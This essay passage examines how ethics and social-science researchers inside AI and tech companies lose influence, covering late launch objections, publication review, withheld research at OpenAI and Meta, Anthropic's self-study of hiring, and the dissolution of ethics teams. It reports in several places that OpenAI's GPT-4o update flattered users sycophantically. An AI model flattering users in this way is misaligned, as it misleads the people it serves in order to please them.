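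*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how warnings fail, drawing on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. They call their main subjects "ethics entrepreneurs", meaning people who have to persuade colleagues to change a product because they have no authority to require it. Most of the colleagues were friendly and agreed with them in principle.

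### How objectors lose

The ethics staff had good experiences with teams that consulted them while still designing a product, but many teams came to them after training a model and shortly before launch. By then, even a sensible suggestion could threaten the launch date. One interviewee, given the pseudonym Sam, remembered teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." OpenAI's Model Behavior team also gave its verdict late. By Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account, HH had already won its user trial, so the team was arguing against a result that managers liked.

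Objectors also had to meet a higher standard of proof. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing users down to prevent harm, but he never saw evidence that strong. Nobody seems to have asked the product team to prove with equal certainty that its product was harmless. OpenAI did not delay a launch over testers' impressions, because A/B tests "seemed to indicate" that users liked the model.

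This inequality comes partly from how companies measure success. A product team gets its launch metric from every trial, but an objector may have to invent a measurement and find the data for it. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed spent their time defining fairness metrics. When one interviewee recommended software for testing whether a model worked equally well for different groups, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. There was often no clear answer or legal standard.

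Siva, a director at a large company, told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company had launch reviews and launch metrics. He said fairness problems rarely surfaced, but academics had publicly criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. If the launch metrics didn't measure bias, he could learn nothing about it from good results.

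Without authority, the ethics staff relied on personal ties. Dave, who worked on user safety, found out which team members had influence and made sure they were present when he showed his results. Kate, a doctoral student, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. These tactics sometimes worked but could fail for reasons that had nothing to do with the evidence, such as a dislike between two colleagues or a reorganization. James had three bosses in three months. Suchman's group at Xerox had the same problem when interested product managers moved to other jobs. The ethics staff may also have known fewer of the right people than they thought. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

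People who objected also took a personal risk. A manager who launches a product with good numbers can point to them if something goes wrong, but someone who delays a launch may never be able to show that the delay prevented harm. Dave left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, without the seniority or protection to do so safely. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work. Some companies have also dissolved whole teams. Some people presumably soften their warnings or keep quiet, but interviews can't show how often this happens.

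Commercial pressure only partly explains why qualitative warnings lose. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including police officers, researchers and members of civil society groups. The interviewees were often strongly committed to the cause, yet their projects still narrowed or postponed some ethical concerns. For instance, features of escort advertisements that a system treats as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. An engineer might see this as an error rate to reduce, while someone who supports sex workers might worry about whom the police will visit. If the team records only the error rate, it loses track of the second concern even though nobody rejected it.

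### The case for trusting the numbers

A manager at OpenAI could reasonably answer that intuitions are often wrong. The GPT-4o update became famous because the testers were right. Companies don't publish long explanations of updates that testers disliked but users were happy with, so nobody knows how common these are. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. But the figure doesn't show how many of the recommendations were good.

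Suppose testers object to 10 of a company's next 50 updates, and 2 of those 10 would have harmed people. If the company always obeyed the testers, it would hold back eight good updates to stop two bad ones. This might still be worthwhile if each delay lasted a week and the harm was serious. It would be harder to justify if one of the delayed updates gave safer answers to suicidal users. A manager can't judge whether a delay is worthwhile without knowing whether the testers are right one time in five or four times in five. Testers could write down what they expect to go wrong before they see the trial results, so the company could later check how often they were right.

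Some product teams in Ali and colleagues' study mistakenly assumed that making a model fairer would make it less accurate. Dave often heard this objection but didn't find that his suggestions reduced accuracy in practice. A simple test of accuracy before and after his changes would have helped him more than another argument.

Numbers can also keep a company from deferring to whoever complains most loudly. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reported that some devoted users were so upset that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Yet in April, vocal users had demanded less flattery. Both groups were sincere, but OpenAI couldn't tell from the volume of complaints how many people agreed with them or which version was better for users. Inside a company, a researcher with strong tastes and a powerful friend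 can sway decisions in the same way. People whom a model treats unfairly may never notice or complain, but a good test can detect the problem without them.

These are strong reasons for OpenAI to have measured sycophancy before April 2025. They do much less to justify launching HH on the basis that users liked its responses, because testers had complained that the model was trying too hard to be liked.

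## What may they publish when the findings hurt the company?

Social scientists inside AI companies often find things that outsiders can't see, such as which users are getting lonelier or which jobs are disappearing, and their employer decides whether anyone else may know. By contrast, users had already seen GPT-4o's sycophancy for themselves by the time OpenAI explained how it had come about.

### How a company can keep a finding private

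In publication review, a company checks a researcher's work before outsiders may see it. Managers, lawyers, privacy specialists and communications staff typically read the draft. They have good reasons to check it, since a paper may identify a user, reveal a trade secret or be wrong. But the same reviewers can also soften or delay a paper without refusing it, by asking for a gentler title or for one more analysis after another until the results are out of date.

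Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for very powerful AI, had helped write several versions of its review policy. When he left in October 2024, he said that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry but that OpenAI's had become too restrictive for him. A year later, when economists at the company were making a similar complaint, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* mentioned his. Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political fundraising committee backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish. He declined to name the firms, so nobody can check what they objected to or whether the papers were good.

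Confidentiality agreements still apply after an employee leaves. A former employee can usually share opinions, but not internal data or unpublished results. OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after Vox exposed it in May 2024.

Lawyers can also use legal privilege, which in the United States keeps a client's confidential requests for legal advice, and the lawyer's answers, out of court. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company can't make a survey result secret by emailing it to a lawyer. But if lawyers commission the study or comment on every draft, the company has a better argument for withholding the documents. Researchers who know a court could read their notes may also stop writing down what they think a result means.

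Company control of the data can limit research even when nobody objects to a paper. Brookings researchers who wanted to know how workers use generative AI found that Anthropic was the best source. OpenAI now regularly publishes aggregated data through OpenAI Signals, where anyone can download it. In June 2026 it also invited outside economists to propose "carefully scoped" collaborations. Outsiders can do useful research on these terms, but the companies choose the categories and the level of detail. An economist who suspects that a published average conceals a badly affected group can't check the underlying records.

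The simplest way for a company to limit damaging findings is to choose what gets studied, because it doesn't have to review studies that never start. In *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's economists explain that they set priorities starting from a strong belief that AI is transformational. That belief leaves plenty of room to study large harms, but a colleague who wanted to test whether AI's effects are smaller than advertised would have to start by doubting it.

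### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025 and went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a farewell message, he wrote that his team was caught between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED reported this in December, and eWeek repeated it in *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED's sources also said that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing results that reflected badly on AI, and that at least one other member of the team had left.

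Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a message to staff that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world as well as studying it, it should also "build the solutions" to the problems it raised. In its public reply, OpenAI described its economists' work as rigorous and said that it covered possible disruption as well as benefits, but did not say whether the company had held back any particular paper.

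Kwon's argument works well for problems OpenAI can fix. If researchers find that ChatGPT gives bad advice about debt, the company can change the model, and users benefit if it does so promptly. The argument works badly for job losses, because OpenAI can't retrain a laid-off bookkeeper or pay her unemployment benefit. Governments can do both, but they need to hear about the problem before anyone has a solution.

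The same idea appeared in a harsher form in April 2026, when Jasmine Sun wrote about OpenAI in *The New York Times*. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarizes her reporting. Anonymous sources told Sun that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs department, had killed or sidelined research on five subjects:

- AI's effects on the environment
- the gender gap in the use of ChatGPT
- differences in use between cities and the countryside
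- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

The sources said OpenAI had a rule against releasing anything about a problem until it had a solution. Lehane said on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

Saunders, a political scientist, concludes that OpenAI stopped research that was politically inconvenient. He may be right, but "killed or sidelined" could describe a finished paper that managers suppressed or a proposal that never got any staff, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen the results. He concedes that reasonable people might not want to make long-run forecasts about such a young technology. OpenAI was evidently willing to publish good news on one of the five subjects, the gender gap among ChatGPT users. In September 2025 its economists reported that the gap had closed, judging by users' first names.

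Of the five, the career research could have mattered most for how ChatGPT behaves. If it had shown, for instance, that the model steers young women away from engineering, the model behavior team could have written a test for that. Dropping the research would have kept that information from the company too.

OpenAI has published some uncomfortable numbers. *The AI jobs transition framework*, which it released in April 2026, put 18% of American jobs at relatively higher risk of automation in the short term. In a workforce of about 160 million, that would be nearly 29 million jobs. Morningstar carried an article that presented the study as an answer to gloomier forecasts, with "just 18%" of jobs in danger. The study also cautioned against "understating long-run impact", which is a reason to do the forecasting that Lehane had reportedly discouraged.

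Some of the economists' results go into the company's public messaging. OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), an issue of the global affairs department's newsletter, used their estimate that at least 4 million Americans had started, run or planned a business in March with help from ChatGPT. The estimate may be sound, although it counts people who used ChatGPT, not businesses that exist only because of it. But economists can't easily show that they are not an advocacy arm when the lobbying department distributes their findings.

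Even if OpenAI published everything it could about how people use ChatGPT, governments would still need hiring records, which belong to employers. Tiku reports that Pamela Mishkin, who led the team for a time before leaving in May 2026, had to explain the limits of usage data to policymakers at an AI summit in India in February 2026.

### Meta

Tiku notes that over the past decade, employees of Facebook and YouTube have alleged that their companies kept research on possible harm to users from the public, or have leaked evidence of it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the longest such record. It employed many researchers, and leaks and lawsuits have since exposed much of their work.

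In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager, gave *The Wall Street Journal* thousands of pages of internal documents. In one slide, researchers had told colleagues, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure, which was widely misunderstood, referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. In a related slide, 32% of those girls said Instagram made them feel worse. If 40 in 100 girls felt bad about their bodies, about 13 of the 100 would say Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers, and that for 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls struggling with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

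Meta was right about the denominator, and girls' own impressions can't establish what caused their distress. But the company made these points after the leak. If it had published the slides itself, with the same explanation, other researchers could have tested the result years earlier. Facebook had learned in 2014 that publishing could also hurt it, when its published experiment on users' emotions provoked outrage.

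Two former Meta researchers who had studied users of the company's virtual reality products, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Sattizahn said that after Haugen's leak, lawyers began to control which questions researchers could ask and what they could record. He and a colleague were interviewing a family in Germany when a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his little brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that his manager ordered the recording and the written notes deleted. Savage testified that Meta avoided establishing how many young children used its headsets, because it would then have had to remove them.

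Meta called the accusations a false narrative assembled from a few examples. It said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including studies of young people's safety. That figure shows that Meta had not stopped all such research, but not which proposals the company refused or what lawyers removed from the ones it approved.

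The most serious case for a social scientist is probably Project Mercury, because it was an experiment. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to a court filing that became public in November 2025, participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project. Managers argued that bad publicity about Facebook had influenced the participants, while some researchers insisted the results were valid. One compared keeping the results quiet to the conduct of tobacco companies. A Meta spokesman said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

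Meta's objection has some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But this problem affects any experiment of this kind, including one that economists at Stanford and New York University had already published. They paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 elections and found a small improvement in well-being. Meta's result therefore agreed with outside evidence. If the company doubted its result, it could have repeated the experiment with a better design, or published the result and explained the flaw.

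In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about teenagers. She applied an exception for legal advice that helps a client commit or conceal wrongdoing. Meta described the messages as routine and said nobody had deleted any findings.

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026, in cases where lawyers used its internal documents extensively. In New Mexico, jurors concluded that the company had misled the public about children's safety and imposed $375 million in penalties. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said she had been addicted to their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Meta rejected both verdicts. Jurors don't have to explain their reasons, so it's impossible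 to tell from the verdicts how much the research mattered compared with executives' emails or testimony.

### Does liability teach companies not to look?

Meta's trials might lead a company lawyer to advise an AI developer not to study whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, or to let only lawyers commission such a study. Jurors are likely to judge a company more harshly if it knew about a harm and did nothing, and a researcher's slide is excellent evidence of what it knew.

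But not knowing about a danger doesn't fully protect a company. In a negligence case, it can be liable for a danger it should have discovered, and European rules require the largest online platforms to assess the risks they create. A company also can't fix problems it hasn't found. OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy and soon had to withdraw it.

Much depends on whether the company would act on bad news. Suppose, for illustration, that a feature harms some of its users. Studying and fixing the harm would cost $5 million. If the company never looks for the harm, it expects to lose $100 million in lawsuits. If it finds the harm and does nothing, it expects to lose $200 million, because jurors will see the study.

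If *q* is the chance that managers would act on the finding, the expected cost of looking is:

5*q* + 200(1 − *q*) = 200 − 195*q*

The expected cost is less than $100 million only if *q* is greater than about 0.51. If a company's lawyer thinks managers would act on four findings in five, the expected cost is $44 million and the lawyer should want the study. The lawyer should not want it after watching managers ignore most of what researchers told them. On these numbers, liability discourages research mainly in companies where researchers already have little influence.

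The calculation leaves out the users, who are better off if the company investigates and acts on what it finds, whatever the cost to the company. It also treats the legal penalty for ignorance as fixed. If courts and regulators raised that penalty, say from $100 million to $180 million, the study would be worthwhile even if managers acted on only one finding in nine.

### Anthropic studies its own staff

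Some companies do publish findings that could hurt them. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that some of its engineers had fewer chances to mentor or work with colleagues, because people now took their questions to Claude first. One said it was sad to need other people less. Anthropic also published an experiment in which junior engineers who used AI did not finish much faster but understood their work less well when tested afterward. Another of its papers covered people who had handed personal decisions to Claude and regretted it, including one who told the chatbot, "You made me do stupid things." Saunders contrasts these papers with the research OpenAI reportedly dropped, and says that publishing bad results has become part of Anthropic's brand.

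The most striking example is a study of Anthropic's own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), whose first author, Nathan Wilmers, is a sociologist. It avoids the problem Mishkin described because the AI company was also the employer, so the researchers could compare how staff used Claude with whom the company hired. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, they used employment records, software logs, calendars, surveys and interviewers' scorecards for job applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees in depth.

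They found that junior staff had fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires since early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of its technical workforce. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, rightly stresses that these are shares, not counts. Anthropic had tripled in size in a year. If a company hires 100 technical staff one year, 27% of them junior, and 300 the next, 9% of them junior, it has hired 27 juniors both times. So the shares alone show that nearly all the growth went to people with more experience, but not that Anthropic hired fewer juniors.

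They also can't show that AI was the cause. A famous, fast-growing company may prefer experienced people simply because it can get them. The survey of managers is better evidence on this point. About a third of those managing machine-learning staff and a fifth of those managing software engineers said they were hiring less because of AI. The interviews also helped, with one employee describing how the need for performance engineers, who make programs run faster, had changed almost overnight.

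The study's most quoted number is harder to interpret. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that by August 2026, Claude agents that employees were directing worked six hours for every hour worked by a person. They counted the time each agent was running, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that every employee worked a 40-hour week. An engineer who ran six agents all day would reach that ratio, whether or not the agents produced six times as much. The researchers did find that the same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools, but acknowledged that people don't adopt tools at random. Someone may have started using one because a busy project had just begun.

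Outsiders questioned why Anthropic had published the study just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the *Guardian* that the study read like the work of a company seeking investment and that no outside auditor had assessed it. His first point is a good reason not to treat the study as simply an admission of bad news. The decline in junior hiring was embarrassing for a company that promises to help society through the transition to AI, but it also suggested to investors and business customers that Claude could do the work of junior engineers. The experiment in which junior engineers learned less is a better test of Anthropic's candor, because it gave customers much less reason to buy.

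The company's economists have contradicted its chief executive as well. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market so far, a month after Dario Amodei had argued that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. In March, according to Anthropic, McCrory's team had found that unemployment had not systematically risen among the workers most exposed to AI, though hiring of younger workers in that group seemed to have slowed. McCrory's ability to say so in public suggests real independence from Amodei, but it is weaker evidence that he could publish a result that hurt sales, because "no significant effect" is a comfortable message for a company that sells AI to employers.

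Publishing the workforce study also didn't reverse the slowdown in junior hiring it described. Anthropic listed measures for its staff, including broad stock ownership, an early warning system for jobs at risk, and moves to other roles. Wilmers and colleagues wrote that none of these directly addressed the slowdown, and that protecting current employees does nothing for people the company never hires. That was unusually frank for a company publication. On the scale of influence, the researchers were heard, but the study doesn't identify any decision about junior hiring that Anthropic changed because of them.

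### Counting what is missing

It would be natural to compare OpenAI and Anthropic by counting the unfavorable papers each has published. But the count can't show how much either company withholds. Consider two invented companies with identical public records:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Studies completed | 40 | 25 |
| Unfavorable results | 20 | 5 |
| Favorable studies published | 20 | 20 |
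| Unfavorable studies published | 5 | 5 |
| Studies withheld | 15 | 0 |

Suppose two AI companies have each published 25 studies, five of them unfavorable. Company A withheld three-quarters of its unfavorable studies, while Company B published everything it found. Someone who has only the papers can't tell which company withheld studies, and may even think both are honest. A third company could have the same record because it avoided studying anything likely to produce unfavorable results.

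Leaks and lawsuits reveal some of the missing studies, but they give a distorted picture. They expose only companies that did the research, and only where somebody was willing to take documents or lawyers found enough injured people to sue. Meta therefore looks worse than a rival that never asked teenagers how they felt about their bodies, even if the rival's product did them more harm.

Medicine had a similar problem when drug companies published their successful trials but not their failed ones. Regulators and journals now expect researchers to register many kinds of trial before starting them, so that outsiders can see when results are missing, although compliance is still incomplete. An AI company could keep a similar public register of its studies. Readers would then know that 15 of Company A's 40 studies were missing, but they still wouldn't know about studies that a manager had rejected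 before they were registered.

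## What happens to teams whose work becomes inconvenient?

A company that dislikes its researchers' findings can hold back a paper, dismiss the researchers, close their team or move it somewhere with less influence. Between 2020 and 2026, Google, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenAI all did at least one of these last three things to people whose job was to find problems with their products. Only a few of those people were social scientists, but the others did similar work and depended on the same managers.

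Former staff often believe that the company punished them for their findings. Companies usually answer that they were saving money or moving the work closer to the products. These explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Punishment for findings | Ordinary cost-cutting | Real move into product teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses their job | People behind a disputed finding | Staff across the company, at similar rates | Almost nobody |
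| The team's checks | Stop, at least on the disputed subject | Shrink along with other work | Continue, and start earlier |
| Authority to object | Passes to someone less critical | Disappears with the post | Stays with someone who can delay a launch |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a manager who has to cut 5% of the staff may well start with the team that keeps objecting. This is partly why it is hard to classify the end of Suchman's group at Xerox and Rabinow's removal at SynBERC.

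### Google's Ethical AI group

The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI group. In 2018 they and several colleagues proposed model cards, short documents describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Google adopted them for some products, and the system cards that OpenAI and other companies now publish grew out of the same idea.

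*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2020 paper that Gebru and Mitchell co-wrote with others, argued that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from more text than anyone can check, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for understanding. Google used such models in its search engine. Fortune (2021) reported that in November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a research manager, told Gebru to retract the paper.

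Gebru set conditions for staying. She also complained to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* quotes her advice to colleagues to stop writing documents "because it doesn't make a difference." Google ended her employment in early December. Fortune (2020) reports that Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, told staff she had offered to resign and the company had accepted, while Gebru said Google had fired her. She later clarified that nobody had used the word "fired". According to KEYT's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru’s exit*, she said Google had rejected her conditions and made her leave immediately because of the email. The dispute had begun with the demand to retract the paper, though the email may explain why Google acted so quickly.

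Dean objected that the paper had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline and that it overlooked recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Alex Hanna, a sociologist in the group, disputed the point about timing when she resigned in February 2022. Her resignation letter, which appears in Hanna and Baker (2022), *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales*, pointed to evidence that Google had approved nearly half of the papers in its system within a day of the deadline. Dean had also said that the review process involved a wide range of experts, including social scientists. Hanna, one of only a handful of social scientists on the staff, called this "patently false".

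If the figure is right, Google often waived its own notice period. The figure doesn't show whether Google approved late papers that criticized its products. Google could check by comparing its decisions on critical and uncritical papers that were equally late.

Hanna drew her explanation from sociology. Victor Ray and other sociologists have argued that an organization can be racialized even if its rules never mention race, because it enforces them strictly against some people and loosely for others. Hanna considered the treatment of Gebru's paper an example. She wrote that Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. At one staff meeting, an executive said the division couldn't report how dissatisfied its Black women employees were, because there were so few that the report might identify them. These facts are good evidence that Black women were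 rare in Google Research, but weaker evidence that Google enforced the rule against this paper because of race.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, citing violations of its code of conduct (Fortune, 2022). Mitchell had been using a program to search her work messages for signs that Google had discriminated against Gebru, and Google accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. In February, Google also put the rest of the group under another executive, Marian Croak, which reduced the responsibilities of Gebru's former manager, Samy Bengio. He resigned in April.

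Croak announced in May that Google would double its staff for this kind of research to 200, so cost-cutting can't explain any of this. Google also didn't move the group into a product team. This is the strongest evidence of punishment, although Google was reacting to protests as well as to a paper, and the paper reviewed published research rather than revealing an internal finding. Google demanded a retraction, but the paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best known in the field.

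### Closures during layoffs

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team's roughly 20 members, including engineers and ethicists, assessed new products and features for possible harm to society. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) notes that a vice president had publicly praised the team only a year earlier. PC Gamer reports that the team advised Facebook Dating, for example, not to let users filter people by race. If managers had wanted the filter and dropped it because of that advice, the team had reached the highest level of influence.

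According to Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its “Responsible Innovation Team”* (2022), Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals but could spend the money better on teams devoted to particular issues. Most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* adds that they had no guarantee of a job. A few months earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had told employees that many teams would shrink. No former member seems to have accused Meta of punishing the team for a finding, so cost-cutting and a genuine transfer of the work to other teams are both more plausible explanations than retaliation.

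In June 2022, Meta announced that it was breaking up its central AI organization because the organization had found it hard to work closely enough with product groups (Meta, 2022). Meta's separate Responsible AI team moved to a department called Social Impact. In November 2023, Meta split up that team too and sent most of its members to work on generative AI. Staff who depended on personal ties to get anything changed had to rebuild them twice in about a year and a half.

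Twitter's machine-learning ethics team achieved more than most such teams. In 2021 it tested the program that cropped photographs in users' feeds and found that the program favored women over men and white people over Black people. The differences were modest, but Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically. Users had complained about the program the year before, so the team was not solely responsible for the change.

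In October 2021 Twitter published a study of political amplification that team members had conducted with outside academics. Since 2016 the company had kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed, so the researchers could measure how much algorithmic ranking increased the reach of politicians' posts. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left, and the researchers could not explain why. In Britain, the algorithm increased the reach of Conservative politicians' posts by 176% and of Labour politicians' posts by 112%.

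Elon Musk bought Twitter a year later and dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees in November 2022. He said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. All but one member of the ethics team lost their jobs. One of its managers protested that the team had been working to make Twitter's algorithms more transparent, which Musk had said he wanted.

The managers who closed the team were not the ones who had allowed the political study, and the study's result gave little support to critics who accused Twitter of favoring the left. So the team probably wasn't closed as punishment for that finding. But Twitter didn't cut all teams equally. It dismissed only about 15% of its trust and safety staff, who dealt with abuse on the site. Musk needed to save money, and he or his advisers evidently thought the company could do without an ethics team. Twitter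 published some of its ranking code in 2023, but it doesn't appear to have repeated the amplification study.

The Microsoft case is better documented because someone recorded a meeting. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product teams apply the company's AI principles, which some found too vague to use, and invented a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product could do harm. In October 2022 Microsoft reduced the team to about seven, mostly by transferring people. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, telling the team in the recorded meeting that senior leaders wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but he promised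 that the team wasn't going away and that more of its work would happen inside product teams. Microsoft eliminated the team five months later, on March 6, 2023.

Microsoft closed the team, which had seven people left, as part of 10,000 job cuts that affected about 4.5% of its roughly 221,000 employees. Even measured against the 30 people the team had in 2020, losing seven is a 23% cut, about five times the company's rate. Companies often cut whole teams instead of a few people from each, so this doesn't prove that Microsoft singled the team out for its opinions. In the same months, it also closed a team of about 100 that was building virtual reality software for industry. A fairer comparison would be with other small, central teams that gave advice and didn't ship a product.

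Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work. Former team members said their job had been to show product teams how to follow those rules. Following one of the team's checks is the best way to judge between these accounts. In 2022 the team tested Bing Image Creator, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that when a prompt included an artist's name, the output was "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. According to employees, Microsoft did neither before releasing the program in its first countries. Microsoft said it had modified the program in response to the team's concerns.

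A similar block arrived in 2023, when OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist. Bing Image Creator then adopted that model. This suggests the team's proposal was practical, but not that its memo led to the block. Montgomery's own explanation was speed, which doesn't quite match punishment, cost-cutting or a real move. The team may have become inconvenient because its work took time, regardless of what it found.

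### OpenAI's teams

The AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for very powerful AI, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. He objected to OpenAI's limits on publishing and wanted more independence, but he didn't describe the closure as punishment. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. The economic research continued, but a year later some of the economists were complaining about limits on what they could publish.

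OpenAI's Model Behavior team is the best candidate for a team that was really moved. Four months after OpenAI overrode the team's doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placed its roughly 14 researchers in the larger post-training group, which trains models after their initial training. Chen wanted their work closer to core model development, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left it to start another research project at the company. The work clearly continues, as OpenAI has since advertised for a post-training researcher on model personality who should be comfortable with problems where "the failures are qualitative".

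The team's verdict on GPT-4o came too late. The move could prevent a repeat, because staff who help design the training can object much earlier. But it also put the team under the head of post-training, whose group is responsible for improving the models the team criticizes. If the team thinks an update flatters users and its new boss disagrees, someone outside the group has to be willing to listen. OpenAI hasn't said publicly who that would be.

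OpenAI made the same kind of change on a larger scale in 2026. In February it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of seven that promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He left in August. In July OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reported that Chen told staff safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during the reorganization.

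Companies and reporters sometimes disagree about whether a team still exists. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this. Both sides agreed that separate people were now responsible for biological and cyber risks, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) found no sign that anyone had lost a job. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company called critical. This is good evidence that at least one check survived the change, but it is only one case, and the former team may have started the assessment.

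Chloé Bakalar's work was closer to that of social scientists. She was a political theorist who led ethics at OpenAI and worked on how people interact with AI, and she left in August after less than a year. Her departure and those of Heidecke and Achiam are not enough to show a purge of safety and ethics staff, because Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced theirs in the same week. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes a source who called the exits an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Comparing the rates of departure would require the number of executives in each area. OpenAI named Dresser's successor immediately and replaced Heidecke with Saachi Jain, so a long vacancy in Bakalar's post would suggest that the company considers ethics less necessary than revenue or safety testing.

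### Google moves a team the other way

In April 2024 Google moved its researchers on responsible AI into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google explained in *Building for our AI future* that the researchers would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026 Google announced that a DeepMind responsibility team of about 90 people would move out of the laboratory and into global affairs, the department in charge of lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make weapons and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users.

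Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its products. Staff told managers they would lose independence and know less about what the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, were doing. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report.

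Google may have had good reasons for both moves, but it described both the transfer into the laboratory and the transfer out of it as improvements in safety, so its description is weak evidence about either. There is no sign that Google was punishing the team for a finding, and cost-cutting doesn't fit well either, since 90 people kept their jobs. The transfer out didn't bring the team closer to the products. It put people who study whether chatbots harm users in the same department as people who argue Google's case to governments, much like the arrangement OpenAI's economists had complained about.

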